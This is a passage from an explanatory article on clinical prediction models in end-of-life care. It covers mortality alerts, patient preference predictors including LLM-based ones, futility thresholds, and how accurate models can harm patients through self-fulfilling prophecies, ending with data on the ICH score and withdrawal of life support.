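| Cancer drugs in the last 14 days of life | 10.4% | 7.5% | 0.25 (0.11–0.57) |
| Intensive care in the last 30 days of life | 16.9% | 15.7% | 1.04 (0.54–1.98) |

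Conversations became much more common, though clinicians still recorded none at 86% of high-risk appointments. Conversations also roughly tripled among patients the model had not flagged, which suggests that the emails comparing clinicians with their colleagues had their own effect. The trial can't separate that effect from the effect of the predictions.

The fall in late cancer treatment is less certain than its odds ratio suggests. The raw percentages correspond to an odds ratio of about 0.7, so most of the apparent effect comes from statistical adjustment. Only 24 patients in the comparison group had received such treatment. Among patients flagged as high risk, the rate fell from 8.3% to 7.2%, which could be due to chance. Manz and colleagues found no significant change in hospital deaths or hospice use, and did not measure DNR orders.

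Chi, Kim and colleagues (2023) studied alerts to doctors about high-risk patients in *Advanced Care Planning for Hospitalized Patients Following Clinician Notification of Patient Mortality*. At a community hospital in St Louis, a researcher messaged the doctor when a model estimated that a patient had more than a 25% risk of dying or entering hospice within 30 days. The study compared 168 of these patients with 168 similar ones at three nearby hospitals that had no alerts. Doctors recorded a discussion of goals of care with 60% of patients in the alert group and 16% in the comparison group. At discharge, 20% of the alert group had a DNR order or some other limit on resuscitation, compared with 7% of the comparison group.

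The alerts may not explain the extra orders, because the hospitals already differed before the alerts began. If patients on comfort care are included, the share with a limit roughly doubled both at the alert hospital (from 12% to 21%) and at the others (from 5% to 10%). After accounting for the earlier difference, the odds ratio was 1.04, with an interval from 0.30 to 3.95, so the alerts could have had no effect on orders or a large one in either direction. The increase in recorded discussions remained, with an odds ratio of 5.11, but the hospitals were not assigned at random, so something else at the alert hospital could have contributed to it.

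A good conversation can end with a patient asking for full resuscitation, so an increase in DNR orders is not in itself a success. Taseen and Ethier (2021) used a better measure in *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models*, counting any recorded decision about resuscitation, including a request for it. At two hospital sites in Sherbrooke, Quebec, doctors had already recorded such a decision in 69% of admissions of patients who died within a year.

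Taseen and Ethier then simulated alerts from four models for the 10% of patients at highest risk. Even if every alert had led to a recorded decision, the share would have risen by only 5 to 11 percentage points. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.79 to 0.86, but only two had a higher net benefit than usual care. The other two mostly flagged patients whose doctors had already had the conversation, or took up time with alerts for patients who were not near death.

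### A model of what doctors would choose

A Dutch system takes a different approach to a related decision, whether to continue life support for a patient in intensive care. Thoral, de Metz and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process*. They invited 75 intensive care doctors at two Amsterdam hospitals to judge 25 hypothetical cases, and 36 doctors judged all of them. For each case, the doctor chose to continue life support, continue it for a one-week trial, or withdraw it.

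The researchers fitted a multinomial logistic regression, which extends logistic regression to more than two options. It calculates one weighted sum for continuing (s₁) and another for the trial period (s₂), with withdrawal as the reference point. The predicted share of doctors who would continue is

e^(s₁) / (1 + e^(s₁) + e^(s₂))

The share choosing the trial has e^(s₂) on top instead, and the share choosing withdrawal has 1.

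A hypothetical 70-year-old patient is moderately frail, is not improving, and had a life expectancy of one to five years before admission. The patient will probably have mild heart problems, moderate lung problems and moderate neurological disability, and might find the resulting physical disabilities acceptable. Applying the published weights to this patient gives two sums, 1.36 and 1.04.

| Patient | Continue | One-week trial | Withdraw |
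|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 50% | 37% | 13% |
| Same, but aged 85 | 23% | 40% | 37% |
| Same, but would probably find the disabilities unacceptable | 9% | 26% | 64% |

These percentages estimate what share of the doctors' colleagues would make each choice, not the patient's chance of survival. The data contain no outcomes because the patients were hypothetical, and the cases did not name a disease. If doctors are too pessimistic about 85-year-olds, the model will reproduce their pessimism, and a perfect fit to their choices would not reveal the mistake.

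The model typically gave a probability of only about 45% to the option a doctor chose, compared with 33% for guessing among three options. Much of the variation in doctors' choices therefore came from something other than the 12 listed characteristics.

The system can still be useful for examining how doctors decide. Before the experiment, the doctors thought expected length of stay would influence them, but it had no detectable effect on their choices. Age had more influence than frailty, which the researchers had not expected. A department that saw these weights could discuss whether to keep them, which is harder when each doctor relies on intuition.

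Doctors at the bedside may treat the majority view as the right answer. A doctor who would continue treatment may hesitate on seeing that only 9% of colleagues agree. Thoral and colleagues acknowledge this risk and display percentages without a recommendation, but a figure like 9% can be persuasive on its own. They also note that in similar experiments members of the public chose withdrawal more often than doctors did, so a model built from patients' choices might give different results. Four of the researchers own, co-founded or work for Councyl, the company that developed the technology. The system has not yet been shown to affect real patients or their families.

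### Could better prediction settle when treatment is futile?

Prince and colleagues distinguish two meanings of futility. Treatment is quantitatively futile if the chance of benefit is too low, and qualitatively futile if the life it would preserve is too poor. A better model could estimate the chance of benefit more accurately, but no amount of data can settle how low is too low. Somebody would still have to decide that, and writers on futility have considered limits of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%.

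As with the two men considering a biopsy, patients with the same forecast can have good reason to choose differently. Suppose two patients each have a 2% chance of surviving CPR with good brain function. One badly wants more time and thinks surviving in that condition is worth 99 failed attempts, so her threshold is 1% and she should have CPR. The other dreads dying during chest compressions and thinks it is worth only nine failed attempts, so his threshold is 10% and he should decline. Because the alternative to CPR is certain death, even a very low threshold can be reasonable.

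Prediction is most likely to settle whether to try CPR when CPR cannot work at all, because the patient's values then make no difference to the result. But a statistical model can't easily establish that CPR cannot work, since showing that the survival rate is even below 1% would take about 300 attempts without a single survivor. PIHCA put only two patients in the Swedish study below 1%, and the people most likely to belong in that group already have DNR orders and never enter the data. A doctor's certainty that CPR would fail therefore has to come mainly from knowledge of the illness, for example that a patient is in the last hours of an untreatable disease.

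Forecasts can settle disagreements about facts. Patients tend to overestimate their chances of surviving CPR, and doctors sometimes overstate how sure they are that treatment won't help. A family that demands CPR because it believes CPR works half the time may change its mind on hearing a realistic figure. But if a family accepts a figure of 1% and still wants CPR, it disagrees with the doctor about whether that chance justifies trying, and a more precise figure won't resolve that. If the model and the doctor disagree, the family may have to weigh the model's forecast as well as the doctor's opinion and its own.

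Prince and colleagues suggest that hospitals could survey local people about when treatment should stop and use a model to compare each dispute with the answers. That would give a threshold some public backing and make its use more consistent. It would also mean judging patients with unusual religious or personal beliefs by what most of their neighbours want. Whoever set the policy would have to justify this, however good the model was.

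Some disputes about futility are really about money or beds. Prince and colleagues note that doctors sometimes tell patients that nothing more can be done when the main obstacle is the cost of treatment. A low predicted chance of survival could make this easier to say, because it looks like a purely medical reason. A hospital may have good grounds for giving its last intensive care bed to someone else, but the patient and family cannot challenge that decision unless they know the reason for it.

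## Can a model predict what an unconscious patient would have wanted?

A survival score can estimate whether CPR would work for an unconscious patient, but not whether the patient would want it. If the patient left no instructions, someone else has to judge what they would have wanted. To help with this, ethicists have proposed a preference predictor, a model that estimates which treatment a patient without capacity would have chosen.

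### Substituted judgement

Most people never write an advance directive, a document that sets out which treatments they would accept or refuse. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* points out that existing directives often fail to cover the situation that arises. Most American states then ask a surrogate, usually the closest relative, for a substituted judgement, meaning the decision the patient would have made if able. Under this standard, a daughter who would want dialysis herself should refuse it for her father if he would have refused it.

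*Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates the factual question in this standard, what the patient would have decided in the present circumstances, from the moral claim that this is the right decision to follow. A model can help only with the factual question. The main alternative standard is best interests, meaning what would be best for the patient overall. English doctors use it for DNR decisions, but the patient's preferences matter under it too.

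Researchers test how well surrogates predict patients' wishes by describing an imagined illness to patients, asking which treatments they would want, and then asking each patient's surrogate to predict the answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarizes 16 such studies with 2,595 patient–surrogate pairs, in which surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates whom patients had chosen did no better than next of kin, and in several studies doctors did worse than either.

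The 16 studies found no improvement in surrogates' accuracy from discussing treatment beforehand. However, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* includes a 1994 study of 50 pairs in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate. The median accuracy across the studies in that review was 71%.

David Wendler, a bioethicist at the US National Institutes of Health, thinks the usual figure of two in three is too high. He told the podcast GeriPal (2024) that it includes easy cases in which nobody would hesitate. In hard cases, such as whether to put someone with moderate Alzheimer's disease on a ventilator, he says accuracy falls close to 50%, no better than chance.

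Surrogates often overestimate how well they know a patient's wishes. Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, studied 667 people aged 50 or over in Switzerland whose partners had answered the same questionnaire. More than 80% felt that they knew their partner's wishes for the end of life rather well or very well, but the share who gave the right answer ranged from 35% to 81%, depending on the question. Surrogates also tend to assume that the patient wants what they themselves would want. Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) reports a study in which surrogates' own views of life with dementia seemed to influence what they recommended.

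### From population surveys to a patient's own words

Shalowitz and colleagues based the first predictor, a single rule, on surveys in which most Americans said they would not want to be kept alive if they could never again reason, remember or communicate. The rule predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of recovering those abilities, and does not want it otherwise. It uses no information about the patient except the prognosis.

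Shalowitz and colleagues applied the rule, which gives everyone the majority's preference, to scenarios from the earlier studies. It was right in 78.5% of cases, compared with 78.4% for the surrogates. (Both did better than 68% because the scenarios that could be used were mostly easier.) On average, then, relatives who had known the patient for decades were no more accurate than the rule.

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler developed the idea into a formal proposal called the Patient Preference Predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, researchers would survey many people about their age, religion, education, values and experience of illness, and about what treatment they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then use the answers of similar people to estimate what an incapacitated patient would want.

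Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, proposed using the patient's own words instead. They would further train a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, on material such as the patient's emails, social media posts, health records and questionnaire answers. Doctors or relatives could then ask it what the patient would have chosen. Ideally, the patient would have agreed to this use while still able to. The model could run on a local computer so that private messages need not go to an outside company.

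### What the tests show

Starke and colleagues built the first preference predictor to use machine learning. The Institute of the History and Ethics in Medicine's *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) summarizes their study, which appeared in *NEJM AI*. They used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in the Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe, which covers people aged 50 and over, and tried to predict whether each person would want CPR if their heart or breathing stopped. They trained three models:

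- a simple model, using demographic facts
- a clinical model, using facts likely to be in a patient's electronic health record
- a personalized model, which added richer information about individual preferences

The researchers divided the participants into five groups, trained the models on four and used them to predict the fifth group's answers, repeating this until every group had been the test group. Accuracy reached 70.6%, and all three models did better than the participants' partners.

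That result is less impressive when compared with giving the same answer for everyone. In Meier and colleagues' sample, which came from the same Swiss survey, 63.3% of people wanted CPR, so always answering "yes" would be right about 63% of the time. The best model improved on this by about seven percentage points, which removes roughly a fifth of the mistakes.

The partners did even worse by this comparison. The questionnaire asked about three medical treatments, and on average people predicted 1.9 of their partner's three answers correctly. Always giving the most common answer would have scored about 2.2. This comparison is a little unfair to the partners because they could also answer "don't know", which the constant guess never does. If Starke and colleagues counted "don't know" as wrong, that would explain some of their models' lead over the partners.

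Surrogates can also have high accuracy despite knowing the patient poorly. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* tested 200 pairs of patients and surrogates on hypothetical strokes. In every row below, the surrogates did worse than guessing the same answer for every patient.

| Choice offered to the patient | Surrogates right | Always giving the commoner answer |
|---|---|---|
| A clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
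| A procedure to remove the clot or the drug | 87% | 90.5% |
| Joining a standard randomized trial or taking the drug | 74% | 78.5% |

A statistic called kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Among the patients, 97.5% wanted the clot-dissolving drug, and surrogates predicted "yes" for the same percentage. If the surrogates had assigned those answers at random, they would have agreed with the patients 0.975² + 0.025² = 95.1% of the time. The observed agreement was 96.0%, so kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is (0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18.

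Hospitals' existing default for CPR is close to always answering "yes". A model with 70.6% accuracy would match the wishes of about seven more people in every 100 than this default. But the default errs only by attempting CPR on people who did not want it. The model would also withhold CPR from some people who wanted it, and they would die as a result.

An accuracy figure counts wrongly withholding CPR and wrongly attempting it as equally bad. Someone who thinks the first mistake is nine times as bad as the second should, by the threshold formula, withhold CPR only when the predicted chance that the patient would refuse it is above 90%. That decision depends on the model's calibration at the threshold, which overall accuracy doesn't measure.

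Some results for personalized AI look much better. Earp and colleagues' later paper, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), cites a study in which researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind interviewed 1,052 people and had a language model answer survey questions as each of them. The model scored 85%. Earp and colleagues suggest that if a medical version could match that, it would do much better than most surrogates.

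However, the 85% is the model's accuracy divided by people's own consistency when they retook the survey two weeks later. If people repeated 80% of their answers, for example, a score of 85% would mean that the model matched 68% of their answers, the same as the figure for surrogates. The questions were also about social attitudes, not medical treatment. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports a newer study in which such "digital twins" did not yet reproduce the views of the people they were modelled on.

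Another 2026 study tested an AI agent trained on medical dilemmas and found 81.7% accuracy in 12 patient–surrogate pairs. Twelve pairs are enough to show that people can complete the task and that the agent does not fail badly, but too few to show that it beats surrogates. If each pair supplied one answer and the agent got 10 of the 12 right, the 95% interval would run from about 52% to 98%. Asking each patient many questions helps less than asking more patients, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. The sample also can't show whether the agent works equally well for different groups, such as religious and non-religious patients. Without knowing how often patients chose the more common answer, we can't tell how much of the 81.7% required any knowledge of the individual patients.

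### Does a more accurate prediction respect the patient more?

The main argument for preference predictors has three premises:

1. A patient who can't decide should get the treatment they would have chosen.
2. Surrogates often choose something else.
3. A predictor would make the patient's choice more often.

If all three premises are true, using the predictor shows more respect for the patient's autonomy. The evidence for the second premise is good. The third has some support from one question in a Swiss survey, where the models were more accurate than partners but not much more accurate than always guessing the same answer.

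The first premise can be disputed even if the predictions become excellent. Some people care more about who makes a hard choice than about what is chosen, and would rather leave it to their husband or wife than to a computer that predicts what they would have chosen. One of GeriPal's hosts recalled research in which most people wanted their surrogate to combine substituted judgement with best interests. Shalowitz and colleagues suggest asking people to record in an advance directive whether they would prefer a surrogate or a predictor. That would settle the question only for people who write a directive, and the predictor is mainly meant for people who haven't written one.

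It is also unclear what the model should predict. A patient with a morbid fear of needles might refuse a drip that would save their life, even though they want to live. Earp and colleagues think the model should base its prediction on the patient's deeper values rather than on the refusal. This seems right, but it makes the model harder to test, because studies compare predictions with the choices people state.

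Researchers in Zurich who considered building a predictor for resuscitation described a similar problem in a BMJ blog post. Hospital records show which patients had a DNR order, but not which would have wanted one. A model trained on those records would learn the hospital's past decisions, including any that went against the patient's wishes.

### Is a group statistic the patient's own reason?

Critics of the population-based predictor object to how it reaches its answer, even when the answer is right. They argue that respecting someone's autonomy means acting on that person's own values, and that a correlation with age or religion is a fact about other people. Shalowitz and colleagues imagine a finding that 90% of highly educated Native American men over 50 would refuse antibiotics for pneumonia if they had advanced Alzheimer's. A particular man in this group might be among the 10% who would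 accept, and even if he would refuse, his education would not be his reason.

One reply is that knowing what someone wants is useful even without knowing why. If a grandfather would not want treatment during a long coma, his family can respect that without understanding his reasons. Surrogates' low accuracy in predicting patients' wishes suggests that they often don't know the patients' reasons either.

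The other reply is to personalize the model by training it on the patient's messages and posts, but Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that this fails. If those texts contain evidence about the decision, relatives and doctors should read them themselves, because training a model on a message loses when the patient wrote it, to whom, and whether it was a joke. If they don't, the model relies on patterns in its general training data, which are again population statistics. Its prediction may then be more misleading than an openly statistical one, because it can sound like the patient.

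Marchegiani proposes software that searches the patient's messages and shows the relevant ones word for word, with their dates and context. The family and doctors would then decide what the messages mean. If a man once emailed a friend that he never wanted to live as his father had after a stroke, his wife could read the email and judge how seriously he meant it.

In a case between Marchegiani's two, a patient might leave hundreds of weak clues about independence, faith or fear of hospitals, none of which settles the question alone. A model might combine these clues better than a tired relative reading a long list of quotations. Researchers could test this by giving relatives the search results and comparing their predictions with the model's. Until somebody shows that the model does better, the search tool has the advantage that people can check its results.

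### Preferences that change with illness

People may also want different things once they are ill. According to an interview in the Harvard Gazette (2025), a young person may say they would not want to live without their legs, yet some people report a better quality of life a year after a devastating injury than before it. The philosopher Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby said on GeriPal that people often wrongly predict how they would feel in a future state. If treatment should follow what patients would want once they had adapted, a perfect prediction of their earlier preference could still lead to the wrong decision.

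The Swiss survey asked people whether they would want CPR in their current state of health, and 85% of Meier and colleagues' sample rated their health as good or better. A model trained on those answers predicts what fairly healthy people living at home would want. An unconscious patient in intensive care faces a very different choice, with a lower chance of survival and a greater risk of disability.

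Defenders reply that advance directives and relatives' memories have the same weakness, and that a model could at least use more recent information. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't make the model's prediction right. Researchers can't easily measure the problem either. They could ask patients who recover whether they agree with the decision, but not those who died after doctors withheld treatment. If a patient might well adapt to a disability, doctors have a reason to keep treating for a while and ask the patient later, whatever the model predicts.

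### Relief or displacement for relatives

Making these decisions can harm surrogates. Wendler told GeriPal that, in some studies, a quarter to a third of them had symptoms of post-traumatic stress, which could last months or years. One surrogate recalled a doctor coming into intensive care and asking, as they heard it, whether to kill their father that day. A prediction that the patient would have refused treatment might ease the distress if part of it comes from feeling solely responsible.

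The same prediction could leave relatives with less say in the decision. A percentage looks like an answer, and a son who disagrees with it may feel he has to prove the computer wrong. Doctors may also give it too much weight, which is a form of automation bias. Earp and colleagues respond that families should be free to ignore the tool unless the patient had asked for it, and that people should remain responsible for the decision. They add that disagreeing with the prediction might lead relatives to notice that they were following their own wishes rather than the patient's, but accept that it could also cause more stress.

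*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* asked 26 people who had made such decisions, and 21 supported the idea. The other five would not use a predictor because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests, not on what the patient would have chosen. Many thought that surrogates' control over how decisions are made should take priority even over the patient's preferences. Some feared that hospitals would use predictions to deny expensive care, or that the predictions would be biased against minority groups.

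These interviews show that many surrogates would welcome the help, but a trial would be needed to show whether it reduces their distress. The case for a predictor is strongest for patients who have no relatives or friends to speak for them, because it would not displace anyone and the doctors may otherwise know nothing about the patient's wishes.

### Does any hospital use one?

No hospital appears to use a preference predictor for real decisions. Experts said in October 2025 that none did, and the projects described since then are still prototypes. In April 2026 Earp and colleagues wrote that they had not yet completed or formally tested their own detailed prototype. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) calls for studies of how fairness standards work in real DNR decisions.

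The most developed project is at the National University of Singapore, where some of the same researchers work. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes software that presents a person with a series of medical situations, learns how they weigh values such as longevity, comfort and independence, and suggests choices in new situations. An early prototype agreed with participants 86.7% of the time, and the team is now extending it as a proof of concept. As with the Swiss result, this figure can't be judged without comparing it to the accuracy of always predicting the more common answer.

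Doctors' interest in using AI for these decisions is mixed. Biller-Andorno, Ferrario and colleagues (2022), in *AI support for ethical decision-making around resuscitation*, interviewed staff at a university hospital, who described making resuscitation decisions under time pressure and without knowing what patients wanted. Many were open to help from AI. German anaesthetists and internists in another study were more hesitant, and worried that AI could not explain its answers or consider a patient's individual situation. *Patient preference predictors revisited* argues that the main obstacle is the design of existing proposals, which ignore how decisions unfold in a particular setting. After a severe brain injury, for example, doctors and relatives may have to decide quickly.

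The software might be more useful before a patient loses capacity. Some commentators have suggested that it could draft an advance directive for the patient to correct and approve. A wrong prediction would do much less harm then, because the patient could correct it. The directive would also record the patient's own decision, so doctors would not have to rely on a prediction later. Efforts to get people to write directives have had limited success for decades, and a draft might make it easier to start. It would not help patients who never used the software, and a tired or trusting patient might approve a draft without reading it closely.

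## How can an accurate model pick the wrong patients to treat?

A doctor deciding whether to treat a patient needs to compare the patient's likely outcomes with and without the treatment. Most clinical prediction models give a single number, based on what happened to similar patients in the past. Some of those patients had the treatment and others did not, depending on the treatment policy of the time. The prediction may be accurate as long as doctors keep to that policy, but still be a poor guide to how they should change it.

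Suppose that half of the patients with certain characteristics received a drug, chosen at random. Their average risk of death is then

predicted risk = ½ × risk with the drug + ½ × risk without it

When half of a group of similar patients took a drug, a model that ignores treatment predicts their average risk. A perfect model of past outcomes would therefore predict 10% both for a useless drug and for one that lowers the risk from 18% to 2%. If a doctor decides that 10% is low enough to withhold the drug, patients lose nothing when the drug is useless, but they face an 18% risk when it works.

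The best-known example is a model of deaths from pneumonia, built in the 1990s. As van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues explain in *The risks of risk assessment* (2024), the plan was to treat low-risk patients at home and admit high-risk ones to hospital. The model gave patients with asthma a low risk of death because doctors, knowing these patients were in danger, had often given them intensive hospital care, which worked. The low risk was correct for asthma patients who got that care, but sending them home would have taken the care away.

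More data or a more flexible algorithm would not have fixed this, because the pattern in the records was real. In *Death by Round Numbers and Sharp Thresholds*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2022) found similar reversals in four datasets, where aggressive treatment had made risk curves contradict the true causes of death. They also found sudden steps in risk near the round numbers at which treatment changes. They recommend models whose workings people can inspect, because a doctor who sees that a model links asthma to a lower risk of death from pneumonia will suspect that something is wrong.

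### A rule that treats the wrong half

In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam and colleagues describe a hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. The treatment has unpleasant side effects, so experts advise using it less. The hospital decides to keep it for the patients likely to live longest, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy, even though their tumours respond better to radiation than slow-growing ones.

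In an invented example, 40 of 100 patients with fast-growing tumours survive six months with radiotherapy, and 20 survive without it. Of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours, 70 survive six months either way.

| Who gets radiotherapy | Survivors, fast-growing | Survivors, slow-growing | All survivors | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (the old policy) | 40 | 70 | 110 | 0.65 |
| Slow-growing only (the model's rule) | 20 | 70 | 90 | 0.75 |
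| Fast-growing only | 40 | 70 | 110 | 0.65 |

The model's rule leads to 20 more deaths, yet it raises the model's AUC, a measure of how well the model ranks patients. With only two possible predictions, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors who had slow-growing tumours and the share of deaths that occurred in patients with fast-growing ones. Under the old policy these shares were 70/110 and 60/90, which average 0.65. Under the model's rule they are 70/90 and 80/110, which average 0.75. Ranking became easier because the rule harmed patients who already had the worse forecast, which widened the gap in survival between the two groups.

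In the last row, the patients with the worst forecast get radiotherapy. This policy saves as many lives as treating everyone and spares 100 people the side effects. To choose it, the hospital would have had to know how much radiotherapy changed survival in each group (20 percentage points in one and none in the other). The survival model can't estimate that, because everyone in its data had been treated.

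A calibration check would have found a problem, because the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% of them now survive. But the usual remedy is to refit the model to recent data, which would lower the prediction to 20% and make withholding radiotherapy look even more reasonable.

### When a rising AUC is bad news

Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a policy of treating patients whose predicted chance of the outcome is above a threshold. They call the combination of model and threshold self-fulfilling if the model's AUC is at least as high under this new policy as under the old one. They call it harmful to a group if that group's outcomes are worse under the new policy. A combination that meets both definitions is a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy.

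The proofs assume a very simple setting. The treatment, the outcome and the single patient characteristic each have two possible values. The old policy treated everyone or no one, the new one treats only one of the two groups defined by the characteristic, and the mix of patients stays the same. Within each group, some patients have the outcome and some do not, both before and after the change.

In this setting, whether a change in AUC is good news depends on what the old policy was and whom the new one treats.

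| Patients the new policy treats | Old policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those at high risk of a bad outcome | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |
| Those at high risk of a bad outcome | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Those with a good predicted outcome | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Those with a good predicted outcome | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy example is in the bottom row. The top row describes a hospital that starts giving a preventive drug to people at high risk of a heart attack. If the drug works, these people have fewer heart attacks, their outcomes move closer to those of the low-risk group, and the AUC falls. A hospital that abandoned the model because of its falling AUC would be giving up something that helped. (The table leaves out cases where outcomes don't change at all.)

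A model can lead to harm even when the treatment helps both patients with a better forecast and those with a worse one. If a hospital reserves the treatment for the group with the better forecast, the model is always self-fulfilling, however well or badly it ranked patients beforehand. If everyone used to get the treatment, the group that loses it is worse off. In van Amsterdam and colleagues' simulations, some harmful policies raised the AUC by more than 0.1.

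This definition of harm compares the new policy with the old one, even if the old one is no longer possible. When a hospital has 50 ventilators and 80 patients who need one, any rule will leave some people worse off than if everyone were ventilated. The useful comparison is with other ways of allocating the 50 ventilators. A hospital that uses a model to predict only who will survive may still choose the wrong patients, because some of those with the best forecasts might have survived without a ventilator.

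Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove a result about calibration. For each group of patients,

change in outcome = change in the share treated × effect of the treatment

Radiotherapy adds 20 percentage points to survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so their survival falls by 20 points when the share treated falls from 100% to 0%. If a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital adopts it, no group's outcome has changed, so for each group, either the hospital treats patients as it did before or the treatment has no effect on them. The paper concludes that such a model is useless for treatment decisions.

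That conclusion is slightly overstated, because the theorem covers only one outcome. Treating only fast-growing tumours leaves survival and calibration unchanged but spares half the patients a burdensome treatment. Still, good calibration after adoption can't be evidence that a model has improved the outcome it predicts, because an improvement would have made its old predictions wrong.

### Three faulty ways of handling past treatment

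Anyone building a model from medical records must decide how to handle the treatments the patients received. Van Geloven and colleagues describe three common approaches: including treatment as a predictor, restricting the data to treated or untreated patients, and ignoring treatment. None generally gives the risk a patient would face with or without treatment.

#### Including treatment as a predictor

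The PREDICT equations from New Zealand estimate the five-year risk of cardiovascular disease from the records of more than 400,000 people. One of the predictors is whether the person takes blood pressure medication. For a woman who smokes, has a systolic blood pressure of 120, has a low cholesterol ratio and takes the medication, the predicted risk is 11%. Changing the medication entry to "no" lowers the predicted risk to 8%.

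The drugs almost certainly don't cause the extra three percentage points. A likely explanation is confounding. Doctors prescribe these drugs to people who have had high blood pressure, which raises the risk of heart disease, and the model doesn't include that history. The 8% is the risk for women with the same readings who never needed the drugs, not this woman's risk if she stopped taking them.

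Adding more predictors can create a different error. OpenSAFELY, a British study of more than 17 million primary care records, modelled deaths from covid-19. Current smokers appeared to have a lower risk of death than non-smokers who matched them on the other predictors, including respiratory disease, which smoking can cause. Comparing smokers and non-smokers who both have lung disease leaves out the harm that smoking does by causing that disease. It may also distort the comparison because non-smokers with lung disease are more likely to have another cause of it, such as a genetic weakness, that also makes covid-19 more dangerous. The researchers had warned against reading the result as an effect of smoking, but some policy-makers did, and France almost excluded smokers from its policies for shielding people at high risk.

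Including treatment as a predictor gives a valid estimate of the treatment's effect only under demanding conditions. The other predictors must account for everything that influenced both doctors' treatment decisions and the outcome. None of them can be a consequence of the treatment, and how patients were selected into the data must not distort the comparison between treated and untreated patients. Researchers usually choose predictors because they improve accuracy, which doesn't ensure that any of these conditions are met.

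#### Restricting the data to treated or untreated patients

A model fitted only to untreated patients does not necessarily give the risk without treatment, because doctors chose which patients to leave untreated. If the PREDICT researchers had used only people who were not taking blood pressure drugs, the woman's predicted risk would again have been about 8%, for the same reason.

Excluding people who start treatment later can be worse. Someone who dies in the first month stays in the data as untreated, while someone who lives long enough to start the drug is removed. This makes the risk without treatment look higher than it is, an error called immortal time bias.

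Models in surgery and intensive care are often fitted only to treated patients. EuroSCORE, which predicts death after heart surgery, was fitted only to people who had the operation. Its developers suggested it could help doctors decide whether to operate. But like AID-SURG, it has no information on how long patients would live without surgery. A patient with a 10% risk of dying in the operation may be right to have it if the disease would otherwise kill them within months.

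Models for extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, have the same fault. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies of such models. All 58 included only patients who had received ECMO, yet the stated main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start it.

#### Ignoring treatment

Most of the remaining models do not account for treatment and predict risk under whatever care patients received. The pneumonia model did this, and so does QRISK3, which does not account for later statin use.

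Suppose a group of people would have an 11% chance of a heart attack or stroke over ten years without a statin. Half of them start taking one soon after the study begins, which cuts their risk by a quarter, to 8.25%. The group's average risk is then about 9.6%. A model fitted to these records will put similar people just under the 10% threshold in the British guideline, partly because half the group took the drug. If doctors withhold statins from patients because of that score, those patients' risk will be 11%, which is above the threshold.

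A high score under current care is also ambiguous. It may mean that patients need more treatment, or that they have already had the best available treatment and it didn't help much. Doctors can't tell which without knowing what current care was, and studies often describe it poorly. A model meant to guide treatment should instead estimate the risk under each option being considered, which requires different data and methods.

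### Withdrawal of life support after a poor prognosis

Evidence from real patients comes mainly from intensive care after a cardiac arrest or brain haemorrhage. Doctors predict that an unconscious patient will not recover, the family agrees to stop life support, and the patient dies. Mertens, King and colleagues (2022) point out in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* that nobody can then find out whether the prediction was wrong. Although the decision to stop may have been reasonable, the hospital records the death as a poor outcome, which makes later forecasts for similar patients more pessimistic. The same happens when resuscitation teams give up early.

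Deaths that follow a decision to withhold or withdraw treatment account for a large share of the data. *Burying our mistakes* reports that they make up as many as 70% of deaths after acute brain injury.

The score most closely linked to these decisions is simple enough to add up in a few seconds. The intracerebral haemorrhage (ICH) score, for bleeding inside the brain, runs from 0 to 6. According to *Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Critically Ill Adults with Intracerebral Hemorrhage*, its developers derived it from 152 patients at two North American centres. A patient gets one point each for:

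- age 80 or over
- a bleed of 30 cm³ or more
- blood in the brain's fluid-filled cavities
- a bleed in the lower part of the brain, near the brainstem

Reduced consciousness can add one or two more points. A drowsy 82-year-old with a 40 cm³ bleed that has spread into the brain's cavities would score 4.

*Association of the ICH Score With Withdrawal of Life‐Sustaining Treatment* (Massad, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studied about 12,400 patients in Florida who had a recorded ICH score.

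| ICH score | Patients | Withdrawal of life support | Withdrawal within 48 hours | Death in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 8,630 | 12.7% | 2.4% | 5.6% |
| 3–4 | 3,214 | 58.3% | 24.2% | 39.1% |
| 5–6 | 581 | 72.8% | 50.8% | 66.3% |

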